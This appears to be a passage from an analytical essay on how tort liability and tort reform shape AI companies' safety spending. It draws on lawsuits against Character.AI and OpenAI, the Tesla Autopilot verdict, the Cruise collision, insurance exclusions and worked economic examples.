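Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. She also sued the company's two founders, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product.

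In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case in October. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. The settlement sums are not public. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of the court records, found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

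Character.AI changed its product several times while these suits were under way.

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | Changes at Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Limits on sexual dialogue with minors, new response to mentions of suicide |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate model for teenagers, reminder after an hour's use, parental controls promised |
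| March 2025 | | Activity summaries for parents |
| September 2025 | More families sue, federal regulators question seven companies, parents testify in the Senate | |
| October 2025 | Two senators announce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | End of open-ended chat for under-18s announced, effective 25 November |
| October to December 2026 | Company files for bankruptcy, state attorneys general raise child safety with the court | Under-18 accounts left out of the sale |

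Character.AI made its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The model for teenagers followed within days of the Texas suit. The largest change, ending open-ended chat for minors, affected about a tenth of the app's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents as reasons for that decision, but did not mention the lawsuits.

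The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children could evade the age limit by entering a false birth date, and that a replacement feature, Stories, still offered minors romantic and violent scenes. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the 2025 conversations that Kentucky describes. One reporter's test is weak evidence, but it suggests that the later safeguards had some effect.

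Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, a day after a referee approved the individual settlements. In a court application it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were only part of the cause. From January to August the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company called its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

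The bankruptcy limits what any later claimant could collect. A buyer has bid just over $32 million for the app, and Disney has bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Together they would raise about $52 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy. For a company in that position, a $300 million verdict is no worse than a $100 million one, and a damages cap set anywhere above its assets would not change its incentives.

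A 2023 interview with Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, hints at how this can affect precaution before anyone sues. He had worked on a chatbot at Google, which decided not to release it. When asked why, he said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that the decision was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". He thought a start-up could move faster. The Kentucky complaint quotes the interview as evidence of recklessness. Shazeer may have been referring to the risk of embarrassment as much as lawsuits, but his reasoning fits the economic model because the same product went from a company with a great deal to lose to one with very little.

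### ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how users reach emergency services.

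The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI was more careful where it faced well-funded plaintiffs and established law. But it could have had good reasons for treating the two differently, since cutting off a suicidal person might hurt them, while refusing to reproduce a song lyric hurts nobody.

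OpenAI had announced some relevant changes before the Raines sued. On 4 August 2025 it said that ChatGPT would remind people to take breaks during long sessions and that it was working to detect distress better. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, about a month after the suit, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour so it could apply stricter settings to minors.

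Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered about a dozen suits against OpenAI to proceed together. By December the number had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The claims now extend beyond suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

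In one case a court directly ordered a precaution. A woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. In April 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order kept an existing safeguard in place. A cap on damages would not affect orders like this, because they don't depend on the size of any award.

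### How Florida and California law affect the chatbot claims

The families have either settled privately or are still waiting for trial, so any calculation needs a hypothetical verdict. Suppose a Florida jury had awarded Garcia $30 million, nearly all of it for noneconomic damages, and assigned 75% of the fault to Character Technologies and 25% to Google. Florida abolished most joint liability in 2006, so Google would owe only $7.5 million. Under joint liability, the family could have collected the full $30 million from Google. If Character Technologies were close to bankruptcy, Florida's rule could have cost the family up to three-quarters of the award.

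A cap on noneconomic damages would have reduced liability more, but Florida has none for ordinary injury suits. A $500,000 cap would have left little more than $500,000 of the $30 million, as in the earlier example of a child's death. An arbitration clause could have kept the case from a jury, as Character.AI tried to do in Texas.

California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, has no such cap either. It keeps joint liability for economic damages but divides noneconomic damages by fault. This division matters most when someone else did the killing. Suppose a man kills his mother after ChatGPT encourages his delusions, and a jury awards $1 million in economic and $20 million in noneconomic damages, with 80% of the fault on the killer. OpenAI would pay the $1 million and a fifth of the $20 million, or $5 million in all. It would pay $21 million under full joint liability and $4.2 million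 if all damages were divided by fault. California voters ended joint liability for noneconomic damages in 1986, which already made most of the reduction the legislature could achieve by dividing damages by fault.

### The Tesla verdict

The case against Tesla reached a verdict, so the calculation can use actual dollar amounts. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

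The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also said Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the jury decide the claims of defective design and failure to warn, as well as punitive damages. The case was expensive to prove because the plaintiffs' expert had to recover crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

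On 1 August 2025 the jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is more. If the multiple applies to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit is $387 million and did not affect the award. Tesla argued that the multiple should apply only to its own share of those damages, which would have lowered the limit substantially.

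| Rule | Compensation Tesla pays | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $129 million | $200 million | $329 million |
| Division by fault (the verdict) | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Division by fault, punitive limit on Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Division by fault, no punitive damages | $42.6 million | Nothing | $42.6 million |

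Florida's rule on shared fault saved Tesla $86.4 million, or 26% of what it would have owed under joint liability. Tesla's reading of the punitive limit would have saved it another $72.3 million. (The first row assumes that McGee, who had settled separately, contributed nothing.)

Tesla's reading of the punitive limit would also have increased what it gained from being less at fault. If the jury had assigned Tesla 23% of the fault instead of 33%, the verdict would have fallen by $12.9 million. With the punitive limit tied to Tesla's share, the same change would have reduced the verdict by $51.6 million, because each dollar of compensation adds three dollars of punitive damages. The tighter limit lowers total damages but gives companies a stronger reason to reduce their fault, provided that juries can measure it.

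Whether $242.6 million was too much depends on how the two lapses combined. If the crash would not have happened without both a distracted driver and a car that let him stay distracted, each lapse added the whole $129 million of harm, as with the missed tumour, and Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is only a third of that. The punitive award raises Tesla's total to 188% of the harm, which would be about right if Tesla paid in 53% of such accidents. I know of no count of how often Tesla pays, but many crashes with Autopilot engaged have led to no payment.

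 Tesla had also won two earlier Autopilot trials in California, in 2023.

A cap on noneconomic damages would have reduced what Tesla owed by more than either rule. The jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million for their grief, and Tesla owed $19.5 million of that. With a cap of $500,000 for each parent, Tesla's one-third share would have been $330,000. Because Florida ties punitive damages to compensation, the cap would also have limited the parents' punitive damages to $3 million under the plaintiffs' reading of the limit, or $1 million under Tesla's.

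These rules also affect settlements. Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Leaving aside legal costs, refusing made financial sense against a $242.6 million verdict only if Tesla thought its chance of losing was below 25%. Against a $170.3 million verdict, that threshold would be 35%.

Tesla made its best-documented safety changes before the verdict. In 2021, the year the family sued, it began using cameras inside some cars to check that drivers were paying attention. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, after a two-year investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. After the verdict, Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing,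 but by then the state's motor-vehicle department had found the name misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise withdrew its cars long before its payment to the victim became public. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not made the dragging clear to regulators. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. In November, it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

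News outlets reported the settlement of roughly $10 million in May 2024. No court ruled on the claim, which would probably have rested on negligence and defective design. State, federal and criminal authorities imposed about $2.1 million in fines, much less than the settlement. But they could also take the cars off the road, and General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in the business.

California's rule on shared fault could have mattered because the driver who first hit the pedestrian fled. If the pedestrian had $4 million in economic losses and $6 million in noneconomic losses, and the missing driver was 60% at fault, Cruise would owe the full $4 million plus 40% of the $6 million, or $6.4 million. Cruise would owe $4 million if all losses were divided by fault, and $10 million under full joint liability. It lost far more than any of these amounts by taking its cars off the road.

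### Whether liability caused the changes

The chatbot companies' changes followed the lawsuits so quickly that the companies must have started work earlier. A company can't design a separate model for teenagers in three days. Character.AI may have expected to be sued, or it may have been responding to Setzer's death. But it made its first announcement nearly eight months after his death, on the day of the suit, so the suit probably affected at least the timing.

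It is harder to tell whether the company feared the damages or the publicity. Newspapers covered Setzer's death when his mother sued, and took much of the detail from her complaint. A lawsuit can therefore make a company act even if nobody expects a large award. A damages cap lowers the payment but doesn't prevent the publicity, unless the cap makes the case worth too little for a lawyer to take. An arbitration clause or a strict fee limit can prevent both the payment and the publicity.

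Regulators and legislators were also pressing these companies at the time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already questioning Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies about children when Character.AI announced its age limit (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Meta promised parental controls for its AI characters that autumn, after Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The FTC's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic began too late to explain these changes, but it could explain later ones. Axios reported in October 2026 that Anthropic expected the inquiry might lead to changes in how it designs its models.

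Companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence either way, because a company facing trial has little reason to announce that a lawsuit exposed a flaw. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, but California's courts allow it in strict product-liability cases. OpenAI's parental controls could therefore help a family there argue that a safer design had already been available.

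Better evidence would come from inside the companies. A memo comparing the cost of a safeguard with the claims it would prevent would show that liability influenced safety decisions, especially if it predated the press coverage and the regulators' letters. So would a settlement that required a particular change, or a safeguard introduced only in states where the company faced larger awards. The Character.AI settlements ended the families' chance to make internal documents public at trial. The 33 cases against OpenAI may still bring such documents out, and state suits can too. A less redacted version of Kentucky's complaint became public in October 2026.

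The public filings show that companies notice liability, but not that it changes their precautions. Character.AI's chief executive blamed its failure on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That explanation concerns the company's finances, not its age limit. Tesla tells investors in its annual reports that it generally pays product-liability claims out of its own funds, so it bears the cost of a verdict like Benavides, but $242.6 million is only about 3.4% of its 2024 profit.

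## Does tort reform lower investment in AI safety?

The argument that tort reform reduces investment in AI safety rests on five premises:

1. General tort reforms lower what AI deployers expect to pay for accidents.
2. Deployers change their behaviour when they expect to pay less.
3. The change is a cut in precaution, and not only in legal defence, contract terms or the range of products they offer.
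4. Findings about doctors and manufacturers carry over to AI companies.
5. The precautions that deployers drop would have prevented serious harm.

Each premise is true of some deployers and doubtful for others, so the conclusion is strongest for a company to which all five apply.

### Which deployers pay less

Most damage caps and attorney fee limits apply only to health care, so they don't protect a chatbot company or a robotaxi operator. Limits on joint liability cover far more defendants, but they help a deployer only when another party at fault can't pay. Arbitration clauses bind only the people who agreed to them.

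A company that sells the same product nationwide also gains little from a reform in one state. If a tenth of a deployer's accidents happen in a state that halves liability, its average liability across the country falls by 5%. Even if liability is its only reason to take care, its accidents rise only from 2 a year to 2.1, and nine-tenths of the extra accidents happen in other states. A hospital with all its patients in the reforming state gets the full 50% reduction. A large drop in expected liability for a national chatbot would require a federal law, similar laws in many states, or an arbitration clause.

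### Liability as one cost among several

In the running example, damages were the deployer's only reason to prevent accidents. In practice, a company that has an accident may also lose customers, pay for repairs, use up managers' time and face trouble with regulators. Suppose each accident costs the deployer $1 million, with $200,000 in expected liability and $800,000 in these other costs. The deployer still spends $7.82 million a year on precaution and has two accidents. Halving liability lowers the cost of an accident by only 10%, to $900,000. The deployer then cuts its spending to $7.61 million and has 2.2 accidents. That is an 11% increase, compared with 100% when damages were the only cost.

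In general, if liability is a share s of what an accident costs the deployer, and a reform cuts liability by a fraction r, accidents rise by

1/(1 − s × r) − 1

| Liability's share of the cost of an accident | Liability falls by 30% | Liability falls by half | Liability disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +43% | +100% | Deployer spends nothing on precaution |
| 50% | +18% | +33% | +100% |
| 20% | +6% | +11% | +25% |
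| 5% | +2% | +3% | +5% |

These figures assume that accidents fall exponentially as safety spending rises. If accidents instead fall in inverse proportion to safety spending, halving liability when it makes up 20% of a company's total cost from an accident raises accidents by 5% rather than 11%.

Effects of this size are close to what the hospital and birth studies found. Zabinski and Black estimated that preventable injuries rose 10% to 15% after caps, and Currie and MacLeod estimated that preventable complications rose about 6%, but Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality. California's cap cut the average award by 30%. If other caps cut awards by the same percentage, a 6% rise in errors would imply that liability was 19% of what an error cost the doctor or hospital, and a 10% to 15% rise would imply 30% to 43%.

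Doctors seldom pay damages themselves, so shares that high make more sense if liability includes the ordeal of a lawsuit, which insurance doesn't cover. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) cite a study of 40,916 physicians in which the average doctor spent 50.7 months, or about 11% of a forty-year career, with an open malpractice claim.

The other costs of an accident may fall along with liability. Suppose $300,000 of the $800,000 in other costs comes from bad publicity that occurs only when victims sue. A cap that halves awards but leaves the number of suits unchanged still raises accidents by 11%. An arbitration clause that keeps half of the suits out of public view halves both the $200,000 in liability and the $300,000 in publicity costs. The total cost of an accident then falls to $750,000, and accidents rise by a third. Two changes that reduce liability by the same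 amount can therefore have very different effects on safety.

Liability's share of the cost of an accident also varies between companies. It was tiny for Cruise, which lost far more by taking its cars off the road than it paid the injured pedestrian. It is probably larger where customers don't know about the accidents or aren't harmed by them. For example, a landlord may remain satisfied with a maintenance chatbot that has endangered another landlord's tenants.

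### Lawyers, redesign and withdrawal

A company can also lower its liability by hiring better lawyers. If liability is the only cost of an accident, the deployer in the running example spends $9.82 million a year on precaution and damages together. Lawyers who halved its chance of losing would reduce that to $8.44 million, so it would pay up to $1.39 million a year for them, and would then let its accidents double. Each further halving of liability saves the same $1.39 million in this example, so the lawyers would be worth just as much after a reform that halves damages. High liability can therefore produce less safety than the simple model predicts, and cutting liability may not free up money from the legal budget.

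Research on innovation gives better evidence of what companies do. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing firms with different liability costs. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research intensity (roughly, research spending relative to a firm's size) by 15%. The link was stronger for product research than for research on production methods, as one would expect if firms were trying to make products safer. At very high levels of liability, the effect turned negative. The study compares different firms at one time, so part of the link may exist because firms with hazardous products also have more to research.

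Galasso and Luo instead studied whether changes in the law that cap doctors' liability affect the companies that invent medical devices. Their model starts from the doctor's choice of device. The doctor values each device at its benefit to the patient minus the chance of a bad outcome times the cost of liability to the doctor. The table gives an invented example on an arbitrary scale.

| Device | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Worth to the doctor when liability costs 0.5 | Worth to the doctor when liability costs 0.2 |
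|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Safer but slightly less useful | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| More useful but riskier | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

A doctor who faces high liability buys the safer device, but after a reform lowers that liability, the doctor buys the riskier one and the inventor of the safer device loses a customer. Whether total innovation rises or falls depends on whether inventors have mostly safer or mostly riskier devices to offer.

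In the study's data, which cover 1985 to 2005, patents for medical instruments fell by about 14% after caps on noneconomic damages. Most of the fall came after five years. It was concentrated in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, with little effect in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general slump in the reforming states is unlikely to explain the fall. Caps did not affect the most or least valuable patents.

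The part of this result most relevant to AI is the effect on demand for safer products. A hospital that expects to pay less in damages for a missed tumour has less reason to pay extra for a diagnostic program that misses fewer. But Galasso and Luo counted patents rather than injuries avoided, and much of the fall in patents came from practising doctors who invented devices in their own states. AI developers sell nationally, and their industry has no close equivalent to these doctors, so the 14% figure can't serve as an estimate for AI developers.

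Liability sharply reduced innovation in at least one case. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers then withdrew from the market for implants of all kinds, because these sales were a small part of their business and now carried a large risk. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even after excluding jaw and breast implants. The suppliers' own research did not suffer. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, not counting any safety gain from fewer implants.

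They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because start-ups that may go bankrupt depend on a few large suppliers. A model developer that had to pay for the mistakes of failed medical start-ups might stop serving medical start-ups. Dividing damages by fault would reduce that risk, as would an exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers of implant materials in 1998. Implant patents recovered within four or five years after that exemption. The comparison is weaker when it comes to who could have prevented the harm. DuPont did not design the jaw implants, but a developer's training decides much of what a medical chatbot tells a patient, so exempting the developer would remove an important safety incentive.

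The later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies through large groups of lawsuits from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending such suits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to market a new device in the same category. Competitors' applications in that category fell half as much, and applications in other categories did not fall. Applications recovered from about the second year after the suits ended.

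Safety seems to have improved in the meantime. Devices introduced during the suits had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. This evidence is limited because nobody recorded how often doctors used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the litigated types in their sickest patients.

A reform could address the cause of the delay, which is that in some courts a redesign made during a lawsuit can count against the company. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before making one. AI companies have not obviously waited. OpenAI, for example, introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Software is quick to change, and leaving a known flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users exposes the company to new claims every day.

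### Safeguards now and research later

AI companies pay for two kinds of safety work. The first is routine safeguards, such as age checks, filters on questions about drug doses, human review of alarming conversations and gradual release to new users. These start preventing accidents soon, mostly benefit the company that pays for them, and are visible to a court. The second is long-term research, in which researchers try to understand what a model is doing internally or train it to reliably do what people intend. The results come late, if at all, and also help competitors.

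Even before any reform, liability gives a company too little reason to do research that its competitors can use. Suppose a project costs $1.5 million and will prevent eight accidents across the industry, each doing $1 million of harm. A company with a quarter of the market will avoid two of those accidents. Under full liability, the project is worth $2 million to the company, so the company funds it. If liability falls by half, the project is worth only $1 million to the company, which drops it. The company saves $1.5 million, but the accidents do $8 million of harm that the project would have prevented. If liability is only a fifth of what accidents cost the company, however, halving it lowers the project's value from $2 million to $1.8 million, and the company still funds it.

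Under negligence law, courts rarely fault a company for research it never did, so tort reform would remove little of the incentive for most safety research. Laboratories also do this research for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. A model that follows instructions reliably sells better, and some researchers would not work for a company that ignored safety.

Galasso and Luo found that the device companies filed relatively more safety-related patents during lawsuits and went back to their old level afterwards. They classed a patent as safety-related if its title or abstract mentioned safety or a problem such as failure or error, which about 6.6% did. Liability seems to have directed research towards a known defect while the suits lasted, but it did not leave the companies with a permanently larger safety programme.

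A deployer that rents its model can't do most of this research itself. Its liability affects the developer through the price the deployer will pay for a safer model, or through a contract in which the developer agrees to cover the deployer's losses. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 disclosed that some of these promises have no cap. If such a promise covers injuries, a reform that saves the deployer money on injury claims also saves the developer money. If it covers only matters such as copyright, injury reforms save the developer money only on claims that victims could have brought against it directly.

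### How AI companies differ from doctors

Unlike an insured doctor, a large AI company pays much of its damages itself. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) expects demand for car insurance to shrink as driverless cars spread, because a manufacturer can bear accident costs that would ruin an individual driver. A company that pays its own damages bears any change in them directly, so the findings on doctors may understate how much it would respond to such a change.

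Doctors also make decisions patient by patient, whereas a company can correct every copy of a system with one update. Suppose the deployer in the running example grows to 100 times its size and each precaution protects all its users at no extra cost. It would have 10,000 accidents a year without precaution. With full liability, it spends $17.03 million on precaution and has two accidents a year, the same number as the smaller company, so each user is 100 times safer. If liability is the only cost it bears from accidents and falls by half, its accidents still double, to four. Growth lowers the cost of precaution per user but does not change the percentage by which accidents rise when liability is cut.

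Many businesses build on a few general AI models, and Weil and colleagues point out that the failure of one model could make many applications fail together. Average effects in hospitals are weak evidence about this kind of accident, because surgeons don't all make the same mistake at the same time.

A company's size also affects how closely it tracks its liability costs. OpenAI and Waymo have lawyers and actuaries who will know when a state changes its damages rules. A dental practice with a booking chatbot probably won't know, just as many doctors don't know their own state's law.

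### Insurers withdraw from AI

Until recently, an ordinary business insurance policy usually covered an injury caused by AI because it did not exclude such injuries. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), it defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Of the two narrower forms, one excludes only the defamation-type harms and the other only injuries from products and completed work.

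Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes 2026) reports that a review of state filings had counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states by the middle of the year. Filing a form lets an insurer use it but does not add it to every policy. An insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler 2026) expected the real extent of the exclusions' use to become clear only as customers renewed their policies.

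Insurers worry that one error can produce thousands of claims at once, such as when a faulty AI inspection system passes an entire production run of defective goods. EconoFact notes that they also lack the records to predict losses. Lyons compares the exclusions to those insurers wrote for hacking about twenty years ago, before a large market for separate cyber policies developed.

Replacement cover for AI has been slow to arrive. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 no admitted policy, meaning one that state regulators had approved, restored the lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, said in November that most businesses had not bought specialised AI policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally also said that standard cybersecurity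 controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, an insurer can't reuse its cybersecurity checklist to decide which deployers deserve a discount.

Losing insurance can make a deployer more careful. Suppose liability is the only cost a deployer bears from an accident, its policy pays 80% of every claim, and its premium does not depend on its accident record. It bears $200,000 of each $1 million accident, spends $4.61 million on precaution and has ten accidents a year. If its insurer excludes AI, it bears the full $1 million and cuts its accidents to two a year. A tort reform that then halves liability raises them to four, still fewer than the ten it had with insurance. But an uninsured deployer that could pay only a fifth of each claim would take no more care than it did with insurance, and its victims would lose the other four-fifths.

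An insurer that adjusts its premium to a deployer's safety gives the same incentive without leaving victims unpaid. If precautions that prevent a dollar of claims also lower the premium by a dollar, the deployer behaves as if it had no insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that companies may respond more reliably to a premium they pay now than to a lawsuit that may never come. They add that some researchers think insurers' ability to monitor their customers is overstated. Caps could make policies easier to price, because insurers would know the largest possible award. A reform might therefore bring insurers back and give small deployers coverage and some supervision, though no study has tested this for AI.

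The largest developers can't buy as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), although one source put the figure much lower. The company had considered setting aside investors' money in its own insurer. The head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry lacks the capacity to cover model providers. These companies will therefore pay most of a large judgment from their own funds. This makes them more sensitive to tort law than doctors are, but only up to the amount they can pay.

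### Disasters that exceed a company's assets

A company can lose only what it has, so bankruptcy works like a cap on total damages. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets could cause a disaster that does $1 billion of harm. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by one in a thousand is worth $1 million a year to the public. But it saves the company only $50,000 a year, and no change in the law on damages can raise that amount, because the company can pay for only a twentieth of the harm.

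A cap on noneconomic damages could matter a great deal to a rich company. Suppose a disaster kills 10,000 people in places that cap noneconomic damages at $500,000 per death. Each death causes $1 million of economic loss and $9 million of noneconomic loss, and every family files a claim and wins. The table includes a company with about $131 billion on hand because Anthropic had about that much, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

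| Company's assets | Pays without the cap | Pays with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $131 billion | $100 billion | $15 billion |

The cap saves the richest company $85 billion and saves the two poorer companies nothing. A company's cash overstates what victims could collect, since other creditors also have claims on it. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

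Even for a rich company, lower damages affect precaution only if the company would survive the disaster's other effects. Customers, investors and governments might abandon any developer whose system had killed 10,000 people. If that would destroy the company anyway, its owners lose the same amount whether the courts award $15 billion or $100 billion. Reputational losses, like liability, can't cost the owners more than the company is worth.

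In a filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. In the worst cases, no court would survive to award damages. Even where courts still function, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous or indefinite bill unfair, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues.

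Dividing damages by fault further reduces what a developer pays when someone misuses its model. A terrorist group that builds a weapon with a chatbot's help has few assets a court can reach. If a jury assigns 90% of the fault to the group, a developer that failed to install reasonable safeguards pays 10% of the damages, except in states that keep joint liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

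Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make companies pay in advance for risking disasters that would bankrupt them, since nobody could collect damages afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm through the same kind of failure that could lead to such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the company had risked.

Suppose a developer's methods create a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm beyond what the company could pay. The expected value of that uncompensated harm is $100 million a year. If the same methods also cause five smaller accidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm, punitive damages of $20 million per accident would make the developer pay the full $100 million.

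Caps on punitive damages would block most of this. Florida, for example, generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Under that limit, each accident could bring at most $3 million in punitive damages, and all five could bring at most $15 million, or 15% of the expected harm. Of the reforms, these caps therefore conflict most directly with using tort law against catastrophic risk. The federal Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful.

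Courts could not adopt the proposal under present law even without a cap. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on injuries that did not occur. Weil accepts that legislation is the more likely route. A court would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and experts' estimates differ by enormous factors. If the true chance in the example were one in a million, the right addition would be $200,000 per accident instead of $20 million.

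The proposal could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer might prevent the five small accidents with a filter that leaves the underlying weakness in place. It would then owe no damages, and it would have removed the only warning of the larger disaster. Weil would base the size of the award on how much the best precaution against the small accident would also have reduced the chance of the disaster. If a better filter would have stopped the accident without affecting the larger risk, the punitive damages would be small. This approach requires technical evidence that safety researchers can't yet supply with much confidence, and it doesn't help when no near misses precede the disaster.

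Weil and colleagues also recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms. An insurance requirement would mean that a company had to satisfy a cautious insurer before release, rather than a jury afterwards. But insurers usually cap their coverage, and a few hundred million dollars is a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that a failure in critical infrastructure might cost. Weil and colleagues would consider easing liability for demonstrably safer technology, such as driverless cars.

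### Regulation as a substitute

A regulator can require a precaution before anyone gets hurt, regardless of the company's assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Another of their reasons is that the effect of liability depends on each company's own estimate of its risks, so the companies that release models most eagerly may be those that have underestimated the danger. A rule that binds every company does not depend on these estimates. Viscusi (1991), in *Product and Occupational Liability*, likewise argued that agencies judge product design better than courts do.

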